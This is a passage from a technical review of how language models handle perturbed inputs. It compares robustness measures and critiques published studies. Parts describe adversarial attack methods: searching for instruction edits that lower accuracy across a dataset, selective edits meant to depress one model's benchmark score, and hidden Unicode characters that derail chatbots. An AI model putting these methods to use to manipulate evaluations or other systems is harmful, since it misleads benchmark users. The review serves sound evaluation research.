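| | Clean | Edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

The accuracies are higher and the losses smaller than in the main results, where Claude scored 78.64% on clean questions. This analysis leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, so the difference again suggests that answer format accounts for some of the main losses.

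Chain of thought reduced the accuracy Claude lost to the edits by 0.41 percentage points, or 15%. (Romanou and colleagues report 17%, which is the reduction as a share of the smaller loss.) The effect is statistically significant, but it is even smaller when the loss is compared with Claude's error rate before the edits. The edits raised that rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without chain of thought and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases.

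Romanou and colleagues think reasoning helps only if the edit doesn't also make the reasoning worse. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated Claude's reasoning slightly lower on edited questions, and higher when the answer was right. But the judge could see the correct answer, so it may have marked reasoning down just for reaching a different one. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5, the most recent model measured, and a model trained to reason at length might behave differently.

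Another possible remedy is to combine several answers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, proposes a majority vote among different models, though as a defence against deliberate manipulation, not random mistakes. Joshi suggests asking the same question in several versions and combining the replies. A vote over many wordings would correct the remaining errors on items with $p_i$ above one half, but lose the occasional right answers on items with $p_i$ below one half.

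## Comparing results across attacks, tasks and model versions

Two models can change places depending on which measure of robustness a study reports. Suppose model A answers 90% of clean texts correctly and 60% of the perturbed versions, while model B falls from 70% to 55%. With $c$ for clean accuracy and $r$ for robust accuracy, the performance drop rate is

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{c - r}{c} = 1 - \frac{r}{c},$$

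which is 30/90, or 33%, for A and 15/70, or 21%, for B. Model A loses a larger share of its accuracy but still gives more correct answers on the perturbed texts.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 55% | A |
| Attack success rate over all texts | 40% | 45% | A |
| Points lost | 30 | 15 | B |
| Performance drop rate | 33% | 21% | B |
| Share of the lead over guessing lost (two labels) | 75% | 75% | Neither |

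The last row assumes that guessing gives 50% accuracy. A's lead over guessing shrinks from 40 points to 10, and B's from 20 to 5. This correction suits random edits better than attacks, because an attack searches for edits that cause errors and can push accuracy far below 50%.

A is the better choice however often perturbed texts turn up, because it is more accurate on both original and perturbed text. The performance drop rate is useful for measuring how much of a model's performance depends on the exact wording. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it beside the attack success rate, which requires answers that are either right or wrong. The drop rate also works with graded scores such as F1.

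### What has to match

Even with the same measure, two robustness figures are comparable only if the experiments behind them agree on several conditions.

| Condition | What can happen if it differs |
|---|---|
| Inputs counted | Counting old mistakes as successes makes an inaccurate model look easier to attack |
| Clean accuracy | A model with few correct answers has few to lose |
| Candidate set | A looser set offers more edits, including some that change the right answer |
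| Query budget | A search that stops early misses errors that a longer one would find |
| Surrogate | Texts made against one model test that model harder than the others |
| Validity filter | Removing heavily edited texts can cut a success rate several times over |
| Prompt | The same model can do much better or worse with another instruction |
| Sample size | A few texts can produce a large difference by chance |

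The choice of attack can determine whether a change to a model seems to improve its robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports two attacks on the same BERT classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 78.0%. TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of texts, and A2T, a faster attack designed for generating training data, succeeded on 25.4%. Training the classifier on another dataset first made it appear less robust under A2T, whose success rate rose to 33.0%, but slightly more robust under TextFooler, whose success rate fell to 64.1%.

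*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes model performance as acutely sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. If each model is given a different instruction, the comparison therefore partly measures the effect of the instructions.

### Changing one part of an attack at a time

TextAttack keeps the parts of an attack separate, so a researcher can replace one paper's search method with another's and leave the rest unchanged. Any change in the success rate then comes from the search, as in Morris and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with GeneticAttack.

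Yoo and colleagues (2020) compared search methods more broadly. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) cite that comparison to justify using greedy search, which they say performs satisfactorily within a reasonable time.

Search methods differ widely in how many queries they need. For a 20-word text with ten candidates per word and at most three edits, a greedy search that ranks the words first needs up to $1 + 20 + 30 = 51$ queries. One that tries every possible edit at every step needs up to $200 + 190 + 180 = 570$. A beam search that keeps the five best texts at each step needs up to $200 + 5 \times 190 + 5 \times 180 = 2{,}050$, and trying every combination takes about 1.16 million. With a cap of 500 queries, only the first search is sure to finish. A ranking of search methods therefore holds for a particular query limit, and a thorough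 search may look worse than a crude one because it ran out of queries.

### When an attack never succeeds

Suppose the robust accuracies of 60% and 55% came from only 20 texts each. Model A then got 12 right and model B got 11. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ texts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

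The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78% for model A and 34% to 74% for model B, so the test gives almost no evidence about which model is better. With 2,000 texts, the intervals would be 58% to 62% and 53% to 57%.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, succeeded 0% of the time. The small samples matter when interpreting this result.

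| Attack | Texts attacked | Successes | 95% interval | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on BERT | 48 | 45 | 83–98% | 48% |
| BERT-ATTACK on BERT | 7 | 7 | 65–100% | 35% |
| BERT-ATTACK on RoBERTa | 7 | 0 | 0–35% | 35% |
| TextFooler on Flan-T5 | 7 | 0 | 0–35% | 35% |

RoBERTa misclassified 13 of its 20 texts before the attack, leaving seven to attack, although a summary table gives its clean accuracy as 20%, which would leave only four. Flan-T5 probably also had seven texts to attack, because its average of 167.57 queries is 1,173 divided by seven.

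The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa reflects a difference in the models or the set-up, though, rather than chance. If seven of the 14 BERT-ATTACK attempts were bound to succeed whichever model they targeted, random assignment would put all seven on BERT only once in 3,432 times.

The clean accuracies suggest a problem with the set-up. Film-review sentiment has two labels, so random guessing gets about 50%, while a properly fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa gets well over 90%. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning and list their reliance on pretrained models as a limitation. Without fine-tuning, the output layer that turns BERT or RoBERTa into a classifier has random weights. Such a classifier may give nearly every text the same label, and whether an attack can change that label depends mostly on the arbitrary gap between its scores for the two labels.

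A model that always gives the same answer would have an attack success rate of 0% and a performance drop rate of 0%. Three models with exactly 35% accuracy on inputs averaging 8.7 words would fit this if each gave a single label to the same 20 texts and that label was correct for seven of them. The published figures don't show whether this happened, and Flan-T5, which generates its answers as text, would need another explanation, such as a faulty prompt. It is also unclear whether the tasks match. The methods description assigns RoBERTa to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but 8.7 words is far too short for a paragraph.

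Gidatkar and colleagues also interpret the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as the computational overhead of its robustness. But the attacker makes those queries, so the count reflects the attacker's work. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) more sensibly treats a higher count as a sign that a model is harder to attack.

### Robustness at each degree of perturbation

RoBERTa does much worse in an experiment with a fine-tuned classifier. Chen and colleagues built RobTest, a toolkit that measures robustness at several degrees of perturbation instead of one. It covers eight kinds of edit: typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words that fit the context, changed word endings, changed syntax and added distractions.

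For each degree, RobTest generates at least 100 versions of a text. The average score is the share of versions that the model gets right. The worst-case score counts a text only if the model gets every version right. RobTest can choose the edits by fixed rules that don't depend on the model, or use the model's confidence scores to find and edit the important words. These are the results in percent for typos when RoBERTa-base classifies SST-2 film reviews.

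| Degree | Rules, average | Rules, worst case | Scores, average | Scores, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |

At the lowest degree of perturbation, the model gets 90.1% of the randomly misspelled versions right, but it gets all 100 versions right for only 35.5% of the texts. If failures were independent and equally likely for every version, the model would almost never get all 100 versions of a text right ($0.901^{100}$ is about 0.00003). The failures therefore cluster in particular texts.

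In the columns based on confidence scores, editing the important words lowers the average, as one would expect, but the worst case is better than with rules. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because concentrating on a few words leaves fewer versions to try. Here too, the worst case is only the worst of the versions that the procedure tried.

A curve also removes the need to choose a single degree. At degree 0.6, the worst-case score with rules is close to zero and would be for most models, so it can't separate a good model from a bad one. Results at high degrees are less trustworthy, too, because the edits more often destroy the meaning. On average, annotators judged only 20% to 31.5% of the texts from three attacks to be valid. Validity generally fell as the degree rose, and the degree predicted the annotators' judgements better than grammar checks, sentence similarity or perplexity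 did.

RobTest therefore gives more weight to small edits in its overall score. With $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n$ for the scores from the highest degree to the lowest, it computes

$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\theta_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the lowest degree gets half the weight in the final score $V_n$ and the next gets a quarter. Applying the formula to the worst-case scores with rules, from degree 0.6 down to 0.05, gives 21.4, which matches the published result. A smaller $\beta$ favors lightly edited texts, so $\beta = 0.1$ would give the lowest degree 90% of the weight. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' advice to use a smaller $\beta$ for risky applications to emphasize heavily edited texts.

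The toolkit defines the degree differently for each kind of edit, so scores at 0.1 for typos and 0.1 for changed syntax aren't comparable. Comparisons between models are safer. RoBERTa-large did better than RoBERTa-base on all eight kinds of edit on SST-2, though Chen and colleagues note that part of its lead may reflect higher accuracy on ordinary text.

### Changing the instruction instead of the data

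Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked the instruction and left the data unchanged. In one example, "calculate the answer to the following problem" becomes "calculate the address to the following problem". A single instruction can serve a whole dataset, so one damaging edit may cause errors on many items. The attack looks for the edit $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{C}$, that does the most damage over the entire dataset $D$:

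$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f([P + \delta, x]),\, y\big),$$

where $P$ is the instruction, $[P, x]$ is the instruction followed by an item, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss. A search took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate for this experiment because their 13 datasets used different scores and the models started from different levels.

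| Kind of edit | Attack | Average drop rate | Range over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | 21% | 6–39% |
| Characters | DeepWordBug | 17% | 5–40% |
| Words | TextFooler | 31% | 15–50% |
| Words | BERT-ATTACK | 33% | 10–52% |
| Added text | CheckList | 12% | 2–25% |
| Added text | StressTest | 11% | 2–25% |
| Phrasing translated from other languages | Semantic | 22% | 8–49% |

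Word substitutions did the most harm and added text the least. The introduction to *PromptRobust* gives an average drop of 39% for word-level attacks, but its results section gives 33%, which matches the table. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages or larger (34 points for BERT-ATTACK), so many edited instructions did little harm while others ruined the score, and a drop of a third isn't typical of either group.

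The effect also depended on the model and the task. These are drop rates in percent, averaged over the attacks.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | MMLU | Maths | All datasets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 24 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 4 | 33 | 11 | 24 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 25 | 14 | 33 | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 51 | 28 | – | 51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 83 | 87 | 41 | – | 69 |

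GPT-4 ties for first place with an 8% drop in performance, but its test was easier. Attacking it directly was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the instructions they had made against ChatGPT, while the other models faced attacks designed for them. In a separate transfer test, ChatGPT's most damaging instructions lowered Flan-T5's performance by only about 3% and UL2's by about 2%, averaged over the seven attacks. The two tests didn't use identical selections of instructions, but in the closest available comparison, GPT-4 looks less robust than the two smaller models, rather than equally or more robust.

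Comparisons between tasks can also mislead when the averages cover different models. The average drop is 26% on SST-2 over six models and 20% on maths over four. The maths average omits Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models, because their output on that dataset was meaningless. For the four models included in both averages, the drop is only 12% on SST-2, compared with 20% on maths.

The transfer test also shows that the drop rate can be misleading when clean performance is low. Vicuna had an average drop rate of −139% on instructions that BERT-ATTACK generated against Flan-T5. A rise in accuracy from 5% to 12% would produce a drop rate of −140%. The drop rate can't exceed 100% unless the score goes negative, but it has no lower limit, so a few large negative values can dominate an average.

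Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, plausibly because the examples demonstrate the task even if the instruction is garbled. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

Zhu and colleagues report that five volunteers compared 100 edited instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. The standard seems to have been lenient, since the volunteers accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with". They did reject an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'", where the original said to choose.

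### Successive versions of the same model

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, revised March 2026) reused these edited instructions to test whether new model versions are more robust than old ones. The study combined the instructions with clean questions from GLUE and adversarial ones from AdvGLUE. The instruction and the question can each be clean or adversarial, which gives four combinations without worked examples and eight with them. All the adversarial texts came from earlier models, so this is zero-query transfer. It tests whether old texts still work, and a fresh attack on each version might find other weaknesses.

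The GPT-3.5 results on SST-2 show why one measure isn't enough. The edited column has an adversarial instruction and clean questions.

| GPT-3.5 version | Clean accuracy | Edited accuracy | Points lost | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 31.8 | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 15.1 | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 31.2 | 42% |

The November version lost the fewest percentage points but the largest share of its accuracy. Neither figure is good evidence of its robustness, because it was already failing before anyone edited the instruction, with 18.9% accuracy on a two-label task. Liu and colleagues read its replies and found that it often ignored the required answer format.

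From June 2023 to April 2024, four GPT-4 versions had clean accuracies of 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and 68.5% on MNLI with worked examples. With an edited instruction, their accuracies were 87.7%, 82.7%, 85.0% and 65.2%. The newest version did worse on the adversarial test mainly because it did worse on the task itself. Its clean accuracy was about 17 points below its predecessor's, and the edit lowered its accuracy by only another 3.3 points. Later GPT-4o versions didn't improve consistently either. On QNLI with an edited instruction, three versions from May to November 2024 had accuracies of 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0%.

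In weekly tests in early 2024, scores under the general name for GPT-3.5 shifted between 12 and 19 February, while GPT-4's scores barely moved over the same weeks. According to OpenAI's release notes, the GPT-3.5 name switched from the June version to the January version on 16 February. A study that gives only the general name may therefore have tested two different models.

Liu and colleagues conclude that updates don't reliably improve robustness in the GPT, Llama or Qwen families. The results support this, but part of the evidence again concerns answer formats. Qwen2-7B scored 1.9% on RTE, another two-label task. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring probably failed to match most of its answers to a label. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama's low scores on QNLI to replies that had the right meaning but didn't match the label "not_entailment".

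They also say that adversarial questions hurt the Qwen models most when the prompt includes examples. They counted lower accuracy on adversarial than on clean questions in 12 of 20 cases for the smallest models, 9 of 15 for the middle group and 8 of 15 for the largest. The total is 29 of 50 cases, compared with about 25 if the adversarial questions had no effect.

To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour. Its score on SST-2 fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. This makes it plausible that training for one purpose damages performance on another, but doesn't establish that this happened in OpenAI's models.

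### Edits chosen to lower one model's score

Edits found by searching against one model usually harm that model most. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) sought this effect deliberately. They edited 285 MMLU questions and their instructions, but not the answer options, to lower one model's score while sparing the others. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

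The first tests used ordinary attacks, run through TextAttack, that did not have to leave any model unaffected. The most effective was BAE, which, like BERT-ATTACK, takes its replacements from a masked language model. These are the three models' accuracies, in percent, on the same edited questions.

| Model the attack consulted | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean questions) | 59 | 69 | 74 |
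| Mistral-7B | 47 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 53 | 69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 51 | 60 | 52 |

Qwen2 leads on the clean questions, but after an attack that consulted Qwen2, Llama leads by eight points and Qwen2 is almost level with Mistral. In every row of Dubrovsky and colleagues' results, the consulted model lost at least 6 points more than either of the others, and Qwen2 lost 13 to 14 points more. These gaps are larger than their description suggests, which calls the selectivity low and says differences rarely exceed 5 points. Anyone who builds an adversarial benchmark with one surrogate therefore unintentionally handicaps that surrogate, and perhaps its close relatives.

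Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a constraint that accepts an edit only if the target model gets the question wrong and the other two get it right. With Mistral as the target, BAE lowered its accuracy by 13 points, while Qwen2's stayed level and Llama's rose by 2. DeepWordBug, which changes characters, gave nearly the same result, lowering Mistral's accuracy by 12 points. With Llama as the target, DeepWordBug lowered its accuracy by only 6 points and did not lower that of the others.

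The results for the remaining three combinations are incomplete. Some scores come only from college chemistry questions, but Dubrovsky and colleagues subtract them from baselines for all subjects. Llama's apparent loss of 29 points when it wasn't the target may just reflect the difficulty of the chemistry questions.

Selecting edits by their effect on two models can reverse the models' order. When BAE targeted Qwen2-7B and rejected edits that harmed Qwen2-1.5B, the larger model's score fell from 74% to 58%, while the smaller model's rose from 58% to 62%. This reversal reflects how the edits were selected more than the models, though Dubrovsky and colleagues take results like it as evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness. A fairer test would reverse the roles, or give the final edited questions to a model that wasn't used in the search.

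They also trained a language model to write selective paraphrases. After three rounds of preference training, in which the paraphraser learns from pairs of more and less successful paraphrases, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy had fallen 10 points from 81%. Sampling paraphrases from the untrained paraphraser had already lowered it by 6 points. Raising a chosen model's score was harder. The best attempt was far from selective, adding 5 points for Qwen2.5 but lowering Llama's accuracy by 16.

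Dubrovsky and colleagues do not report any human check of the edited questions. One of their examples replaces the marker "Answer:" with "note". The models could write only one token, and any reply other than a valid letter counted as wrong, so an edit like this could lower a score by disrupting the answer format. Such an edit would help someone manipulate a leaderboard as much as one that made the model misunderstand the question, but its effect might disappear in a rerun that accepts longer replies.

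## Diagnostic studies: why small edits change the answer

Accuracy figures show how often an edit causes an error but not why. To find out, researchers can compare a model's internal activity on clean and edited text, or they can change one thing and check whether the answer changes. Changing one thing can establish a cause, provided nothing else changes at the same time, while comparing activity shows only a correlation.

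### Misspellings and unfamiliar tokens

Misspelled words usually break into several tokens because a tokenizer's vocabulary is mostly strings that were common in the text used to build it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the tokens for "doctor" before and after a typo swaps its last two letters.

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do / ct / ro |
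| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc / ##tro |

The ## marks a piece that continues a word. The pieces "do", "ct" and "ro" also occur in many words unrelated to medicine. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a model has to learn to associate all the token sequences for a word, including those for its misspellings, with that word.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split. Rare words could explain this correlation, since tokenizers split them more often and they may also be harder to understand. In one example about ostriches, replacing "bury" (which the tokenizer splits into "b" and "ury") with "hide" corrects the model's prediction, but that edit changes the word as well as the number of tokens.

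Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and training documents, but different tokenizers. Each model had about a billion parameters. The main test had 40 easy questions, such as how many days there are in a week, which native speakers translated into four other languages and then edited. The models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy to English typos, scanning errors and similar noise, depending on the tokenizer.

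The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost the least accuracy, but it was also the least accurate on clean questions. Its accuracy fell 10% from 88%, while that of the model with Llama-3.2's tokenizer fell 15% from 100%, so the Llama-3.2 tokenizer's model still answered more of the edited questions correctly. The difference between tokenizers was clearer with styled Unicode letters, which reduced the accuracy of 13 of the models by between 51% and 61%. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts styled letters to plain ones before it splits the text.

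An edit can also cause errors without splitting a word into several tokens. When "week" became "weak" in the question about days, six of the 14 models got it wrong, although each word is a single token.

Splitting words into single characters does little harm to large models if the letters stay the same. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) made every character in the GSM8K school maths problems a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 85.3% to 58.6%.

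Misleading tokens seem to reduce accuracy more than numerous ones do. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two after each. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the letters beside it. The anomaly disappeared once they forced every character into its own token, which is good evidence that the merged tokens caused it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) similarly separates retokenization from typos, with matching settings for how many tokens to re-split and how many typos to add.

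### Cue words

A classifier can learn to rely on a few words that usually predict the answer. If "perfect" appears mostly in favourable reviews, relying on it works well until an attack replaces it with a synonym that the classifier associates less strongly with praise. TextFooler's word ranking tests for this dependence, and Chen and colleagues found a sign of it when typos in important words lowered RoBERTa's average accuracy more than typos placed by fixed rules.

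A model's dependence on a few words isn't necessarily a flaw, because people also judge a review largely by its adjectives. The attack by Morris and colleagues that changed "film" to "films" is better evidence that a model relies on a faulty cue, since no reader would take the plural as praise.

### Word overlap and negation

In natural language inference, a hypothesis that repeats words from the premise often follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to expose this shortcut. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but it reverses who paid.

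McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MNLI. The models did well on ordinary MNLI pairs but mostly scored far below chance on the HANS pairs for which relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Adding similar pairs to the training data greatly improved the results, which suggests that a shortage of counterexamples had encouraged this shortcut. The experiment is from 2019 and doesn't show whether current models still rely on overlap.

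Negation can become a shortcut in the same way. If "not" and "nobody" occur mostly in contradictory pairs during training, a model may predict "contradiction" whenever either word appears. BERT's low score on the CheckList part of AdvGLUE is consistent with this, but those texts test negation and time together, so the score alone doesn't show that BERT uses this shortcut.

### Format, position and unusable answers

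Changing the layout of a text can change its tokens even if every word stays the same. Many tokenizers, for instance, have different tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. Altıntaş and colleagues rewrote simple maths in LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, so that a plain 6 had a dollar sign on each side. The models lost an average of 22% of their accuracy. The researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of having the models write replies, so failures to follow an answer format can't explain the loss.

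The order of the answer options matters if a model tends to pick, say, option A whatever it contains. To detect this bias, a researcher has to reorder the options and check whether the model picks the same text or the same letter. The studies of internal activity below don't test for this bias because none of them uses multiple-choice questions.

When a model writes its own reply, it can solve the problem and still be marked wrong. Zhuo and colleagues accepted only a bare integer inside a marked box, so "10,000" counted as wrong when the answer was "10000". They added no noise to the formatting instructions, which should reduce format errors, but the published accuracies don't separate these errors from failures to understand the problem. The same ambiguity affects the result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell below chance when quotation marks surrounded the prompt.

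### Noise after every character

To discourage cheating in online exams, Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors after every letter, space and punctuation mark in the questions. A candidate sees an ordinary question, but anyone who copies it into a chatbot also copies the hidden characters. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens, and three of them are noise.

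The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Clean | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
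| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's score on 100 programming-contest problems fell from 60.8 to 40.8 when three noise characters were inserted for each original one, making three quarters of the text noise. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-30B's thinking mode fell from 53.2 to 0.8. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama 3.1 70B did much worse than the smaller Qwen3-30B.

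Irregular noise was harder to handle than regular noise. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems with exactly one insertion per character, but only 25.8% when the number varied randomly between zero and two. Using a single variation selector throughout also did far less damage than drawing from all 256. Asterisks did more damage than a repeated invisible character. The model did better on a Chinese translation of the problems than on the English originals.

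Longer inputs also lowered accuracy on perturbed text. Zhuo and colleagues began each problem with a background passage that didn't help solve it. Adding the longest passage barely changed accuracy on clean text, which was 93.2%, but it reduced accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% on text with a hidden character after every visible one.

To learn how the models handled the altered text, Zhuo and colleagues checked whether they rewrote the problem cleanly before solving it. With one insertion per character, Qwen3-30B in its non-thinking mode did so correctly in 22.4% of its replies and with errors in 44.9%. It solved 93% of the problems it had rewritten correctly, 28% of those it had rewritten with errors, and 33% of those it hadn't rewritten. In these figures, only correct rewriting is associated with success, though the researchers draw that conclusion about rewriting in general.

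The correlation could arise because some problems are easier both to restore and to solve. The study therefore also changed the prompt. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B rarely rewrote the problem unprompted, and a worked example raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. The new prompts helped, probably by getting the models to rewrite the problem, but they also indicated that the text contained noise.

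What happens inside the model is less certain. Qwen3 wrote "the" as one token, not letter by letter, which Zhuo and colleagues take as a sign that it recovers the meaning implicitly instead of following a rule such as "skip every second character". They also found that some attention heads, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, attended mostly to the real characters. The cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for clean and noisy text was above 0.6 in most layers, but on one problem it fell as the noisy text grew longer.

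These observations fit implicit noise removal but don't rule out the alternatives. A model could separate the letters by a rule internally and still write whole words, because that is how it normally writes. A similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated texts would be. Zhuo and colleagues didn't switch off the heads that attended to real characters, so we don't know whether the model needs them.

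### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, switched off parts of language models. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only the definitions each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token.

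A typo adds tokens as well as changing letters, so Tsuji and colleagues needed to separate the two effects. For every misspelled definition, they made a correctly spelled one with the same number of tokens. If "youneg" became "you / neg", the control might be "y / oung". With $s_n$ for a neuron's average activation, its typo score was

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\big).$$

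"Typo neurons" are the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. Every model tested had many of them in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the late ones. A high score alone can't show whether a neuron repairs typos or is disrupted by them.

The next table shows Gemma 2's accuracy in percent after the researchers zeroed the outputs of either typo neurons or an equal number of random neurons.

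| Gemma 2 | Clean text, random off | Clean text, typo neurons off | One typo, random off | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 98 | 84 | 87 | 73 |
| 9B | 99 | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| 27B | 98 | 96 | 94 | 91 |

Switching off the typo neurons did more damage than switching off random ones, so the models do use them. But the extra damage was almost the same on clean and misspelled text: 14 points on both for the 2B model, 6 on both for the 9B model, and 2 on clean text and 3 on misspelled text for the 27B model. The experiment gives little reason to think that these neurons specialize in repairing typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process general grammar and word structure.

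The attention heads that reacted most to typos were no more specialized. In the 27B model, switching them off reduced accuracy on misspelled text to 67%, while switching off random heads reduced it to 33%.

### Six kinds of edit, layer by layer

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of edit on 300 Wikipedia passages, using four sizes of GPT-2 (released in 2019) and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. Their measures included output divergence and negative log-likelihood. Output divergence is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and edited passages, divided by the length of the longer one. Negative log-likelihood is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. The results below are for the smallest GPT-2 at an edit rate of 30%.

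| Edit | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The ranking of perturbations depends on the measure. Random characters changed the continuation most, while random tokens made the text least predictable. The ranking also depends partly on whether the edit rate applies to characters or words. Changing each character with 30% probability alters about 83% of five-letter words ($1 - 0.7^5$), whereas replacing words with synonyms at the same rate changes at most 30% of them.

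The log-likelihood is an imperfect measure of damage. It fell from 7.21 to 6.73 when the rate of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, as if the heavier edits had done less damage. The measure appears to score the edited text itself, so it also depends on how predictable the inserted characters or tokens are.

To follow the edits through the layers, Chan and colleagues compared the internal vectors for clean and edited text using centred kernel alignment (CKA). With $a$ and $\tilde a$ for the two tables of vectors, one row per token, after subtracting each column's average,

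$$\text{CKA}(a, \tilde a) = \frac{\|a^\top \tilde a\|_F^2}{\|a^\top a\|_F\,\|\tilde a^\top \tilde a\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement, even if one is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and it stayed relatively high for shuffled tokens.

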